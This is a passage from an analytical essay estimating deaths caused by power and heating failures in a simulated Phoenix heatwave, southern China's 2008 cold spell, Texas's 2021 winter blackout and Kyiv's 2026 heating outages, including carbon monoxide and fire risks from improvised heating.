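In the simulation, the blackout raised the average temperature residents experienced by 6.4 °C in Phoenix, where air conditioning is more common, but by only 1.6 °C in Detroit, where many residents were already hot before the power failed. Stone and colleagues conclude that widespread air conditioning may make a city more vulnerable when the grid fails.

With the power on, the simulated heatwave killed 15 people per 100,000 in Detroit and 1.3 per 100,000 in Phoenix, which is much hotter. Heatwaves come every few years, but long blackouts during them are rare, so air conditioning would save many more lives than would be lost by depending on it, unless someone could cause such a blackout at will.

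Reflective roofs and shade trees keep working when the electricity fails. Stone and colleagues reran the blackout simulation twice, once with highly reflective "cool roofs" on every building and once with trees shading half of every street except interstate highways.

| Change in the blackout toll | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with street trees | −14% | −19% | −27% |
| Deaths with cool roofs | −21% | −23% | −66% |
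| Emergency visits with street trees | almost −70% | – | −8% |
| Emergency visits with cool roofs | −80% | – | −15% |

The 66% for Phoenix has the same flaw as the death toll. Cool roofs lowered the average experienced temperature there by 1.3 °C, which the conversion turned into a much larger drop in equivalent outdoor temperature. With the ratio of 3 from Atlanta and Detroit, cool roofs would prevent just over a quarter of the deaths in Phoenix, a share similar to those in the other two cities. The small effect on emergency visits in Phoenix is probably due to the cap, since many simulated residents were so far above the limit that slightly cooler air made no difference.

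The model may overstate the benefit of trees because it assumes that they have plenty of water and turn all the sunlight they catch into evaporation, which is optimistic in a desert. It may also understate the benefit because it leaves out the shade they cast on houses. Phoenix aims for 25% tree cover by 2030 and had about 12% when the study came out, according to Axios' *Heat wave and black out would hospitalize half of Phoenix residents* (2023). Cool roofs would be quicker to introduce, and Los Angeles already requires heat-reducing roofs.

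## Southern China, 2008, and Texas, 2021: cold in places built for mild winters

In January 2008, snow and freezing rain settled over southern China, where few buildings have heating, and the cold lasted about a month. Ice built up on power lines until they snapped, and the city of Chenzhou, in Hunan province, went without mains electricity for well over a week. In February 2021, a shorter but much more severe freeze hit Texas. Nearly every Texan home has heating, but most of it runs on electricity, and more than two-thirds of the people on the state's grid lost power. Southern China was like France in August 2003, where homes had no air conditioning, while Texas was like Phoenix, where residents depend on it.

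### A month of cold in unheated homes

The Chinese government counted 129 deaths in the 2008 disaster. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Health impact of the 2008 cold spell on mortality in subtropical China*, estimated 148,279 excess deaths. They analyzed daily non-accidental deaths in 36 communities across 15 provinces, from December to March in the years 2006 to 2010. They defined a cold spell as at least five days in a row with an average temperature among the coldest 5% of winter days for that place. The 2008 spell lasted 26.5 days on average, with a mean temperature of 1.5 °C, compared with 9.4 °C on ordinary winter days.

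Their model has this form:

log(expected deaths) = baseline + cold spell over the past 27 days + humidity + wind + season and year + day of the week

The cold-spell term distinguishes the 2008 spell, cold spells in other winters and ordinary days. It allows each cold day to affect deaths for almost four weeks, because cold kills slowly. Added up over that time, the 2008 spell raised deaths by 43.8% (interval 34.8% to 53.4%). For each of four regions, Zhou and colleagues then calculated:

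excess deaths = excess risk × normal daily death rate × days of cold × population

The total implies a plausible normal death rate of about 6 per 1,000 people a year, since China's official rate at the time was about 7, including accidents. Applying the interval for the 43.8% to the total gives a range of roughly 118,000 to 181,000 deaths. The population is less certain. Zhou and colleagues give 784 million for the 15 provinces, but the 2010 census figures add up to about 850 million. The toll is 19 deaths per 100,000 people using their figure and 17 using the census.

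The larger uncertainty is whether the 36 communities, which the researchers chose partly for the quality of their records, represent most of southern China. Zhou and colleagues also had no data on influenza, which peaks in the same months. *Short-Term Effects of the 2008 Cold Spell on Mortality* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2012) offers a partial check on both points. It covers three places in Guangdong, the province around Hong Kong, and uses a simpler method, comparing deaths during the cold spell with deaths on the same dates in 2006, 2007 and 2009.

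| | Guangzhou (two districts) | Taishan | Nanxiong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily low, 2008 cold spell | 6.1 °C | 6.1 °C | 2.3 °C |
| Average daily low, same dates in other years | 13.7 °C | 13.1 °C | 9.5 °C |
| Rise in deaths | 43% | 35% | 52% |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people aged 75 and over | 248 | 259 | 427 |

These rates leave out people who died after the cold spell ended, so the full toll in the three places was probably somewhat higher. Using a model that allowed for influenza deaths and delayed effects, Xie and colleagues estimated that deaths rose 60% in Guangzhou, 72% in Taishan and 55% in Nanxiong, though so few people died in Nanxiong that the rise there could be due to chance. A national toll of 17 to 19 per 100,000 fits these results well.

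Old people accounted for most of the deaths. In the national study, deaths rose by 65% among people aged 85 and over and by 18% among those under 65. Deaths from respiratory disease rose by 62%, and deaths from heart disease and stroke by a little over 50%. Deaths rose by 23% in hospital wards, 45% in people's homes and 80% in emergency rooms. Many patients seem to have reached hospital late or not at all. Xie and colleagues cite a report that nearly a quarter of ambulance calls in southern China went unanswered.

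### How many of the deaths came from the power cuts

Zhou and colleagues had no data on outages, so their total includes both people who were cold because the electricity had failed and people whose homes would have been cold anyway. The best clue to the proportions comes from Guangzhou, where nights averaged 6 °C, too warm for ice to bring down the city's power lines. Deaths there still rose by 43%, so cold rooms were enough to produce a rise as large as the national one.

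The regional pattern also suggests that the power cuts were not the main cause. Deaths rose by 54% in central China, which includes Hunan, and by 53% in the far south, most of which had no ice. They rose least in the south-west, by 36%, although it includes Guizhou, one of the provinces where ice damaged the grid most. The intervals around these regional estimates are wide, and the sample may not include the worst-affected towns.

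Daily deaths during the 2008 cold spell were 26% above the level on ordinary winter days, compared with 9% during cold spells in the other four winters. Those spells averaged 2.3 °C, only 0.8 °C warmer than in 2008, so average temperature cannot explain the gap. The gap is partly because the 2008 spell lasted longer, so that more of the delayed deaths fell within it, and because its afternoons were 2 °C colder. Blocked roads, overloaded ambulances and power cuts may explain the rest.

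Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of low temperatures from the added effect of many cold days in a row. Low temperatures raised deaths by 22.5%, and the added effect was 9.4%, with an interval that includes zero. These estimates don't show whether the outages added to the deaths, because the power was off on many of the coldest days in the data, so the model would count deaths from an outage as deaths from low temperature.

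Most of the 148,000 people would probably have died even if the electricity had stayed on. The toll indicates what happens when hundreds of millions of people spend a month in rooms not much warmer than the air outside. It may understate the deaths in a population that had never lived that way, because people in southern China were used to wearing coats and padded clothes indoors. Even so, the region remains more vulnerable than the heated north, and *Assessment of mortality risks due to a strong cold spell in 2022* again found greater risk in southern China.

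### Texas: electric heating and thin insulation

Winter Storm Uri reached Texas on 13 February 2021 and brought several days below freezing to most of the state. The best evidence on the blackout is a survey of 1,500 adults, reported in the University of Houston's *The Winter Storm of 2021*. It covers the 213 counties on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which have 91.5% of the state's people. From 14 to 20 February, 69% of respondents lost power, for an average of 42 hours and a median of 36.

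ERCOT had planned short power cuts that would rotate between neighbourhoods. But among those who lost power, the longest unbroken outage averaged 31 hours, and more than two-fifths had at least one outage of over 24 hours. Almost half of the people surveyed lost running water as well. Only 18% of those without power left home, most of them for the house of a relative or friend nearby.

Texan homes were badly prepared to lose power in cold weather. According to Skiles, Rhodes and Webber (2024), in *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls*, 60% of them rely mainly on electricity for heating. Most of the others burn gas, but a gas furnace normally needs electricity to run its fan, so it also stops in a power cut. Texas had no mandatory energy code for buildings until 2001, and only 14% of homes have as much roof and ceiling insulation as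 the model building code recommends for the state.

Consider the case of two homes that are at 20 °C when their heating fails, with −5 °C outside. By the cooling formula in the first section, a leaky home with a time constant of 30 hours would fall to about 4 °C after 31 hours, while a home with a time constant of 100 hours would still be at 13 °C. Many frail people would be in danger in homes like the first, but few people would die in homes like the second.

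Thin insulation also made the electricity shortage worse. A leaky house needs more heat as the weather gets colder, just as a heat pump, which draws warmth from the outdoor air, becomes less efficient. Skiles and colleagues simulated the state's buildings during the storm and compared electricity demand with what the power stations produced. With recommended ceiling insulation, fewer draughts and better-sealed ducts, peak demand would have fallen from 88.7 to 68.0 gigawatts and the total shortfall by 72%. Fitting heat pumps without insulating would have increased the shortfall by 42%. Insulation would have made the blackout smaller and kept homes warm for longer once it began.

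### The official count and the excess

The Texas Department of State Health Services (DSHS) published its final count at the end of 2021. It lists 246 deaths, which Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down by cause:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to extreme cold, leading to hypothermia | 161 |
| Worsening of an existing illness, for example after missed dialysis or loss of oxygen | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
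| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

Of the 161 people who died of hypothermia, 125 were 60 or older. Other reports give a lower figure for deaths from cold because the department also classified deaths by how they were related to the storm. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports 148 direct deaths, 92 indirect deaths and six that were possibly related. According to OK Energy Today's *Texas Winter Storm 2021 Death Toll Reported as 246* (2022), 146 of the 148 direct deaths involved hypothermia. The other 15 or so hypothermia deaths were presumably classified as indirect or possibly related.

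Some of these people would have been in the cold even if the electricity had worked. KUT (2021), Austin's public radio station, described 17 deaths linked to hypothermia in the local medical examiner's records, and at least four of the dead were homeless.

BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated the total death toll from the CDC's weekly death counts. Its reporters fitted a model with a long-term trend and a seasonal curve to deaths from 2015 to 2019, and used it to predict deaths in each week of 2021. They then subtracted deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying cause. In the week ending 20 February, Texas had 702 more deaths than expected (range 426 to 978). Ariel Karlinsky, an economist and statistician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave a preliminary estimate of 814, without a range, in the slides *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*. The two estimates do not strongly confirm each other,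 because Karlinsky had reviewed the BuzzFeed analysis and both rely on official death records.

COVID-19 was still killing many Texans that month, so it is an obvious possible source of error in the estimates. But Karlinsky told KUT (2022) that in the weeks before the storm, excess deaths in Texas had moved in step with recorded COVID-19 deaths, and both were falling. During the blackout, excess deaths jumped while COVID-19 deaths kept falling. An unrecorded wave of infections is unlikely to have come and gone in a single week.

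Deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 that week, according to BuzzFeed News, and deaths from diabetes also jumped. At least 175 other deaths had no recorded cause yet. If the toll was 702, hypothermia accounts for just under a quarter of it. That is far more than its usual share of cold deaths in rich countries, as expected in homes close to freezing, but heart disease probably killed at least as many people as hypothermia.

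The official count omits, or nearly omitted, several of the deaths that BuzzFeed News describes. Julius Gonzales, who was 80, drove to his dialysis appointment and found the clinic closed because it had no power. He died in his unheated mobile home the next morning, and his death certificate lists cardiovascular disease as the cause. The county's chief medical examiner said that his office would have counted the death if the family had told investigators what had happened. After a journalist contacted her, the medical examiner in Galveston changed the recorded cause of death for an 89-year-old woman whose oxygen supply had been off for about 18 hours. Only about a dozen of the state's 254 counties have a medical examiner. In the others, elected officials who need no medical training decide the cause of death.

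### Did the neighbouring states have the same cold?

BuzzFeed News ran the same model on Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma to separate the blackout's effect from the weather's. The storm hit all five states, but none had outages as widespread and prolonged as those in Texas, or a similar spike in deaths. In HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), Karlinsky argues that the loss of power, not the temperature or the storm, therefore caused most of the excess deaths in Texas.

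The direction of this argument is probably right, since Oklahoma was colder than most of Texas that week. But the five states have small populations, which makes a spike in deaths hard to see. At the Texan rate, Oklahoma would have had about 95 extra deaths and New Mexico about 50. Chance alone can move a week's deaths up or down by almost 60 in Oklahoma and about 40 in New Mexico, and errors in the model add to that. The comparison makes it unlikely that all five states had a rise as large as Texas's, but a rise half as large could easily have gone unnoticed in any of them. The cold alone might therefore explain a substantial part of the Texan deaths.

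The neighbouring states differ from Texas in more than their power supply. People and road crews in Oklahoma, Arkansas and New Mexico are more used to freezing weather. Louisiana and Mississippi are better matches, but together they have fewer than 8 million people. Some of the neighbours also lost power at times. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) notes that the Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in Oklahoma and parts of several other states, also used rolling blackouts.

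A CDC team made a rougher count for the whole country by searching news reports daily until 2 March. Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States*, list 136 deaths, including 91 in Texas, 13 in Kentucky and one in Oklahoma. The one death in Oklahoma fits Karlinsky's argument. Kentucky fits it less well, because its 13 deaths amount to about 0.3 per 100,000 people, the same rate as in Texas. But news reports miss most deaths, and Texas later counted far more than 91.

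Comparing places inside Texas avoids some of these problems. A later University of Houston (2021) report found that 91% of people in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, lost power, compared with 64% elsewhere on the grid. Outages in the county lasted an average of 49 hours. According to Fox 4's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*, Harris County had 43 of the official deaths, or 0.9 per 100,000 people, compared with 0.8 in the rest of the state. The difference should have been much larger if outages were the main cause of the deaths, but the coast was milder than the north, which may have cancelled out the longer outages. Travis County, which includes Austin, had 28 deaths, or 2.2 per 100,000, though careful certification may explain much of this higher rate.

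The most thorough test within Texas is *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025). It covered 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 nursing homes, 231 of which had reported losing power or water. For homes with and without an outage, it compared weekly death rates in the month before the storm with those in the second to fifth weeks after it. Rates fell in both groups as COVID-19 vaccines arrived, but the weekly rate fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes without an outage and by only 0.15 in homes with one. The difference of 0.13 points (interval 0.03 to 0.23) comes to about 40 extra deaths over four weeks among roughly 8,000 residents, or about 500 per 100,000.

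The extra deaths were not clearly due to cold. The difference was not statistically significant in homes that lost only power or only water. In homes that lost both, it was 0.60 points (interval 0.04 to 1.16). Homes reported their own outages without saying how long they lasted, and COVID-19 declining at different speeds could explain some of the difference. Downer and colleagues also excluded the week of the storm and the week after it, so their result covers only later deaths, which BuzzFeed's one-week count of 702 leaves out. If the same delay occurred among old people living at home, that count is too low.

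The blackout probably caused most of the excess deaths in Texas, but it did so in combination with the cold. At the death rate of Spain's ten-hour blackout in mild weather, about 65 of the 18.4 million Texans who lost power would have died. A longer outage in mild weather would cause more deaths, but hardly 700.

### Death rates in the two disasters

| | Southern China, 2008 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
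| Length of exposure | 26.5 days of cold | 42 hours without power |
| Excess deaths | 148,279 | 702 (426 to 978) |
| Per 100,000 residents | 19 | 2.4 (1.5 to 3.4) |
| Per 100,000 exposed | About 19 | 3.8 (2.3 to 5.3) |
| Period over which deaths count | Cold spell and up to 27 days after | One week |

The table treats everyone in southern China as exposed because few homes there had heating. For Texas, it counts only the 18.4 million people who lost power. The Texas rate is slightly too high because it assumes that all the excess deaths were among those people. Karlinsky's figure of 814 deaths would give a rate of 4.4 per 100,000 people who lost power. The official count of 246 deaths gives 0.8 per 100,000 Texas residents.

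The death rate per day of exposure was about 0.7 per 100,000 in China and 2.2 in Texas. The Texas figure includes accidents, which raises it relative to the Chinese one, but it counts deaths for only one week, which lowers it. Texas had a smaller share of people over 75 than a typical European country, so an older population in the same conditions would have had a higher rate. The rate was most likely higher in Texas than in China because Texas was several degrees colder at the coldest point and its residents had no experience of living in cold rooms. People in southern China also had weeks to adjust, while a Texan home could go from 20 °C to nearly freezing in two days.

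As with the Spanish blackout, the daily death rate in Texas is a poor guide to a longer outage. Most homes were still cooling when the power came back, so the second day was probably more dangerous than the first, and a fourth or fifth would probably have been worse still. But more people would leave home as time went on, if they had somewhere warm to go.

### Carbon monoxide and fire

People without heating burn whatever they have. The University of Houston asked those who had stayed at home without power how they kept warm:

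| Source of heat | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Gas oven or cooktop | 26% |
| Wood fireplace or stove | 16% |
| Gas fireplace | 15% |
| Portable petrol or diesel generator | 12% |
| Grill or smoker, indoors | 8% |
| Outdoor propane heater, indoors | 5% |

Others sat in running cars, and some burned their furniture. Fuel that burns without enough air gives off carbon monoxide, a gas with no colour or smell. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, binds carbon monoxide more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen, so the brain and heart run short of oxygen while the person is still breathing normally. The early symptoms are headache, dizziness and nausea, which are easy to mistake for flu or exhaustion, and someone who is asleep may never notice them.

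Generators are the most dangerous source of carbon monoxide. *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning and Flooding*, a review of poisonings after floods and power cuts, attributes up to 76% of carbon monoxide deaths in disasters to them, and notes that a 5.5-kilowatt generator emits as much carbon monoxide as six cars. If that is a kilogram an hour, a fairly low figure for a generator of that size, the concentration in a closed house with 250 cubic metres of air would reach 1,200 parts per million in about 20 minutes. American safety guidance classes that level as immediately dangerous to life. In a closed garage it would take a few minutes. Opening a window slows the build-up but lets in the cold, and people who have blocked every draught to save heat have also removed ventilation that might have protected them.

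According to Fox 4, the 19 Texans who died of carbon monoxide had used generators, grills or heaters, or run vehicles, in enclosed spaces. Some died because ice blocked their appliances' vents, so even people who used their heating as intended were at risk. ProPublica reports that more than 1,400 people sought emergency or urgent care for poisoning during the week of the outage, only about 400 fewer than in all of 2020. Texas was one of six states with no statewide requirement for carbon monoxide alarms in homes, which keep working in a blackout if they run on batteries.

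Fires killed another ten people, including three who died of smoke inhalation in a house fire in Austin, according to KUT. Carbon monoxide and fire together account for 29 deaths, or about 0.16 per 100,000 people who lost power. That is 12% of the official count but about 4% of the estimated excess. The figure of 29 is probably nearly complete, since a poisoning or a burned house is hard to overlook. Many families in southern China must also have burned coal or charcoal indoors, but the Chinese estimate contains no such deaths because Zhou and colleagues excluded accidents.

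Causes other than hypothermia killed younger people as well as old ones. Downer and colleagues report that 58.8% of the 246 official victims in Texas, about 145 people, were 60 or over. Of these, 125 died of hypothermia, so only about 20 of the 85 people who died of other causes were in that age group. A healthy 35-year-old would be very unlikely to freeze to death in a Texan house in two days, but could easily die of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator.

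Improvised heating probably also saved lives. If the survey is representative, more than a million people were in homes where somebody lit a grill or smoker indoors, and nearly all of them survived. Hypothermia killed more than five times as many Texans as carbon monoxide and fire combined. A wood stove with a working chimney could keep one room warm for as long as the fuel lasted. Gas cooktops and fireplaces also helped in homes that still had gas. If the gas had failed along with the electricity, many of those families would have had to stay cold or light a grill indoors.

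## Kyiv, 2026: apartments without heat at −20 °C

Kyiv has much harder winters than Texas or southern China, and its apartment blocks hold heat better than a typical Texan house. But most of the blocks depend on district heating, much of it from combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe out their waste heat as hot water. One such plant can supply several hundred blocks, and sometimes thousands, according to Amnesty International's *Ukraine* (2026). In January and February 2026, Russian missiles and drones repeatedly cut off this supply in a city of about three million people. Power cuts also stopped lifts, water pumps and the electric heaters residents had plugged in instead.

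### How long the heat was off

The attack on 9 January cut the heating to nearly 6,000 of the city's roughly 12,000 apartment buildings. Engineers restored most of them within a week, but attacks on 20 and 24 January and 3 February undid much of their work. Missiles and drones hit two combined heat and power plants several times, and the city eventually gave up on restoring heat to more than 1,100 buildings that winter. *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine’s civilians* (2026), by the UN human rights monitors of HRMMU, describes the damage.

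| Date | Apartment buildings without heat |
|---|---|
| 9 January (attack) | Nearly 6,000 |
| 15 January | About 300 |
| 20 January (attack) | 5,635 |
| 21 January | About 4,000 |
| 22 January | 2,600 |
| 25 January, a day after another attack | About 1,800 |
| 3 February (attack) | 1,170 |
| Late February | More than 1,000 |

The figure for 15 January is from Euromaidan Press' *300 Kyiv buildings still without heat six days after Russian strike* (2026). The next three are the mayor's, from Kyiv Independent's *Around 25% of Kyiv's residential buildings remain without heating* (2026). Amnesty International gives 15% of buildings, or about 1,800, for 25 January. The February figures are from Sawyzkyj's *In freezing Kyiv, Ukrainians endure without heat, power* (2026) and the Ukrainian News Agency (2026).

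If we combine these figures and assume that 1,100 buildings stayed cold until mid-March, the average building went about eight days without district heating. Less than a tenth of the buildings accounted for about half of the total time without heat. In *Kyiv is not ready for this* (Doluda, 2026), one resident says her mother's building had almost no heating for nearly a month and a half, and no hot water until the summer.

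Eight days is too low an estimate of how long people were cold. Officials counted a building as heated if its radiators were lukewarm, and a doctor in Kyiv told Amnesty International that her flat stayed very cold with such limited heating. Power cuts could also interrupt the heating in buildings that still had a district supply. On the morning of 21 January, almost 60% of Kyiv had no electricity.

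Restarting a plant did not always restore heat, because water had frozen in the pipes and burst them. The Ukrainian News Agency reported that full repairs would have to wait until the frosts ended and would last until autumn. In the meantime, residents of the unheated buildings used electric heaters, and the energy companies tried to exempt those buildings from scheduled power cuts.

News reports put the lowest outdoor temperature at −25 °C, but the lowest figure in hmh.news' *The winter of 2025-2026 in Kyiv was the coldest* (2026) is −20.2 °C, on 10 February. The −25 °C figure may be from a colder spot outside the centre. January was 4.4 °C colder than normal, and the winter as a whole was the coldest since 2010–11.

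### Inside the flats

In Pechersk, a wealthy central district with thick-walled brick buildings, some flats without extra heating fell to 3 °C, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia tries to freeze Ukrainians to submission, families try everything* (2026). The slow-cooling home in the first section (time constant 100 hours) would reach a similar temperature, 1.5 °C, after four days at −10 °C outside, according to the cooling formula. Other flats stayed much warmer. Nadiia, who lives on a 14th floor, measured 12.5 °C in the second week of severe power cuts. Her heating worked whenever the electricity did, and neighbouring flats may have passed on some warmth. Her son's classroom was at 11 to 12 °C, so the parents kept their children at home.

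How people coped depended largely on whether they had gas. Many older blocks have gas hobs, and residents left the burners on for hours. One burner gives off around 2 kilowatts, about ten times as much heat as two resting adults, which can keep a kitchen fairly warm if the door is closed. One woman told Amnesty International that her family built an arch of bricks over the flames, stood pots on top and then carried the hot pots into other rooms. The bricks store heat but don't add any. Some DIY shops ran out of bricks. Many newer high-rises have electric cookers, so in a power cut their residents had no heating, no hot food and often no water.

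Others slept fully dressed under every cover they owned, with bottles of hot water at their feet. Some put up camping tents on their beds and lit candles inside. A candle gives off roughly 80 watts, nearly as much as a resting adult, which is enough to noticeably warm a small tent. It can also set the tent on fire, and it uses up oxygen from the small amount of air inside.

Carbon monoxide killed 23 people across Ukraine in February, according to UNN's *In February, there were 83 cases of carbon monoxide poisoning in Ukraine* (2026). UNN gives no separate figure for Kyiv, and the total includes villages where people heat with stoves every winter. Even if all 23 people had died in Kyiv, the number would be small compared with the rise in deaths there.

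### Warming tents and leaving the city

The State Emergency Service put up large tents in the city's residential districts and heated them with generators. They were open day and night, and people could warm up, eat a hot meal and charge their phones. One woman told Amnesty International that she went every day for about three hours. A few hours of warmth give the body a break from the strain of the cold, and warming up in a tent is much safer than heating a bedroom with an open flame.

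But the tents gave the least protection to the people in most danger. A frail person on the 14th floor cannot reach a tent in the courtyard when the lift is out. Amnesty International spoke to relatives of older and disabled people who were stuck in freezing flats for this reason, and HRMMU reports that the authorities had to move some people into institutions. In France in 2003, being confined to a bed or chair was the strongest risk factor for death among old people living at home. The same may well have been true in Kyiv, since people who cannot move about produce less body heat and cannot fetch hot water or light a stove.

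After the first attack the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, advised residents who could leave to do so. He later said that 600,000 people had left in January, a figure his office had worked out from mobile phone billing data. The city's military administration did not confirm the figure, and its spokesperson, Kateryna Pop, argued that the electricity shortage would have been less severe if that many consumers had gone. Her objection is weak, because the shortage came from damaged power plants and lines, and people who stayed in cold flats were using more electricity for heaters. However, the mayor's office might have counted people as gone when their phones had a flat battery or no network.

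If the number is right, about a fifth of the population left, close to the 18% of Texans who moved out when their power failed. Leaving is the most complete protection if the destination has heat. Some residents looked for village cottages with a wood or coal stove, but rents and fuel prices rose steeply. People with savings, a car or relatives in the country could go, but many of the oldest and poorest could not.

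### Why the city recorded no deaths

On 6 March the city administration stated that it had officially recorded no deaths from cold caused by heating or power failures. It acknowledged isolated deaths from hypothermia since January, but attributed them to cold outdoors and said most of the victims were homeless. Rumours had circulated about the winter deaths of two residents, 82-year-old Pavlo Loiko and an 88-year-old woman in the Podil district. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026), the authorities said forensic examinations had found chronic cardiovascular disease in both.

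That finding does not show whether the cold killed them, since heart disease is one of the main ways cold kills. An examiner can rule out hypothermia by examining the body, but cannot tell whether a heart attack would have happened in a warm room. A volunteer who visited elderly people in freezing flats expected doctors to record such deaths as strokes or respiratory failure. Michele Heisler, medical director of Physicians for Human Rights, also thought cold could raise deaths from heart and lung disease without anybody recording hypothermia. She said the risk peaks five or six days after severe cold and some effect lasts for up to 23 days. By her figures, the last deaths from the coldest day, 10 February, would have come only days before the city's statement.

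Zero deaths is surprisingly low, even counting only hypothermia. In Texas, hypothermia killed about 0.9 people per 100,000 who lost power. At that rate, it would have killed about 13 of the roughly 1.5 million people living in the buildings that lost heat on 9 January. Kyiv's blocks cool more slowly than Texan houses and its residents own winter clothes, so the true number could be lower. But some flats were close to freezing, and Heisler considers hypothermia a real risk for old people below 9 °C. According to health ministry figures in the BEARR Trust's *Ukraine* (2026), 1,642 people across Ukraine sought emergency treatment for frostbite or hypothermia in January, 183 of them in Kyiv. Those figures do not separate people who got cold at home from people who got cold in the street.

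### About 2,000 more deaths than the year before

The civil registry gives a very different picture. In the first half of 2026 it recorded 20,121 deaths in Kyiv, 11% more than a year earlier and the largest increase in the country. Deaths in Ukraine as a whole rose by 4% to 259,853, the first increase in five years, according to Hromadske's *Deaths in Ukraine nearly four times higher than births* (2026). The rise in Kyiv is:

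deaths in the first half of 2025 ≈ 20,121 / 1.11 ≈ 18,130

rise ≈ 20,121 − 18,130 ≈ 2,000

The rise is about 66 deaths per 100,000 people if three million lived in the city, or 17 times the rate among Texans who lost power. Chance variation between two half-years of this size is about 200 deaths, so it cannot explain the rise.

Comparing deaths with the previous year gives a crude estimate of excess mortality, because deaths in Kyiv might have risen anyway. They rose by 2% in 2025 while falling by 2% nationally, according to Opendatabot's *Mortality decreased by 2% over the year* (2026). Deaths outside the capital rose by about 3.8% in 2026, calculated using the national total for the first half of 2025 from 112.ua (2025), and whatever raised them may also have raised deaths in Kyiv.

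| Expected deaths in Kyiv based on | Extra deaths | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first half of 2025 | 2,000 | 66 |
| The same, plus another year of 2% growth | 1,600 | 54 |
| The same, plus the 3.8% rise elsewhere in Ukraine | 1,300 | 43 |

The last row probably subtracts too much, because other Ukrainian cities also lost heat and power that winter, and some of their extra deaths must have had the same cause.

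These totals don't break deaths down by date, age or cause. Kyiv normally has about 100 deaths a day. If all 2,000 extra deaths fell between 9 January and the middle of March, daily deaths were about 30% above normal for more than two months, which would be obvious in monthly data. Mortality displacement can explain little of the rise over the six months, because anyone whose death the cold brought forward by only a few weeks would have died before July anyway.

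### Cold weather, influenza, air strikes and population

More people die in a very cold January even when the heating works. With a baseline of 100 deaths a day, a January 4.4 °C colder than normal would bring about 40 extra deaths at the Eurowinter survey's rate for southern Finland and about 290 at its rate for Athens. A cold February would add some more, and the rise from 2025 would also be larger if that winter was milder than normal. The weather alone could therefore account for a few hundred deaths, but hardly for most of the rise.

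Deaths fell in two neighbouring countries, which makes a regional epidemic an unlikely cause. Poland had almost 1,000 fewer deaths in the first quarter than a year before, out of about 112,000, according to TVP Info's *Ujemny przyrost naturalny w I kwartale 2026* (2026). Hungary's deaths fell by 4.1% in the first half of the year, according to the Hungarian Central Statistical Office's *5,790 children are born and 9,167 people lose their lives* (2026). These declines are weaker evidence about the effect of cold, because neither country's winter was necessarily as cold as Kyiv's.

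Influenza was mild by the official measure. In mid-February Kyiv had 12,290 new cases of influenza and similar infections in a week, or 416 per 100,000 people, which was 31.8% below the threshold for average intensity, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Children and adults are getting sick more often* (2026). That rate assumes a population of 2.95 million, which makes no allowance for people who had left. If 600,000 were away, the true rate was about 520, still below the threshold of about 610. The count must also have missed some sick people who stayed at home instead of seeing a doctor. Across Ukraine, the health authorities reported six influenza deaths in the last week of January. The general practitioner Hanna Serova told the Kyiv Independent that she was seeing far more influenza than usual, even among vaccinated patients. If cold flats helped to spread influenza, the resulting deaths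 would also count toward the toll of the heating failure.

Air strikes killed far too few people to explain the rise. hmh.news' *In Ukraine, 9,374 civilians were affected in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports 1,302 civilian deaths in all government-controlled territory. Even if all of them had been in Kyiv, about 700 of the extra deaths would remain unexplained. Most civilians killed in the war die near the front line. Missiles and long-range drones, the weapons that reach Kyiv, killed 54 people nationwide in January, according to HRMMU, and 60 in February, according to UN in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Soldiers' deaths are harder to rule out. If the registry includes soldiers whose families live in Kyiv, a batch of late registrations could raise the total even if nobody died of cold.

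The population could also have grown, since Kyiv takes in people from the front-line regions. As a rough check, births in 2025 fell by 1.5% in Kyiv and by 4.5% nationally, which fits a city that was gaining residents relative to the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, births fell by 16% in both, so there is no sign that Kyiv was still gaining. However, births are a poor guide to the number of old people, and some pregnant women may have left the city to give birth somewhere with reliable power. The departures in January would have reduced the population. If several hundred thousand people were away for weeks, the higher number of deaths occurred among fewer residents than usual, and Kyiv's total may not include people who died after moving.

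### How many died because the heat failed

Soldiers' deaths and population growth are the weakest points in the case for blaming the cold, and the length of the heating failures is a separate check on it. District heating was out for an average of eight days, a period in which about 800 people would normally die in the whole city. In southern China in 2008, a month in cold homes raised deaths by 44%. The same rise in Kyiv would mean about 350 extra deaths. In Texas, deaths roughly doubled while people were without power, assuming a normal death rate of about 700 per 100,000 a year. A doubling in Kyiv would mean about 800 extra deaths. To produce 1,300 extra deaths, the death rate in the unheated flats would have had to rise by about 160%, and to produce 2,000, by 250%.

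Such large increases are possible for very old people at 3 °C, but unlikely across whole buildings, many of which never got that cold. More likely, many flats that nominally had heating were also dangerously cold, and part of the rise had nothing to do with the energy supply. A range of 350 to 1,300 deaths, or about 12 to 43 per 100,000 residents, seems more reasonable than the full 2,000. Like the excess in Spain and Texas, it would include some people the outages killed in other ways. Serova mentions patients who could not run their oxygen concentrators, and HRMMU reports that hospitals postponed procedures.

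No excess-mortality study of that winter appears to have been published. *Winter's Toll*, an assessment of cold-related illness and energy damage during the invasion, dates from 2025. A good study would need daily deaths by age and address, and the dates each building lost and regained heat, which the city's utilities presumably have. Comparing the 1,100 buildings that stayed cold with similar ones nearby would remove the effects of weather, influenza and national trends, though the study would still have to trace people who moved away.

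### The winter of 2026–27

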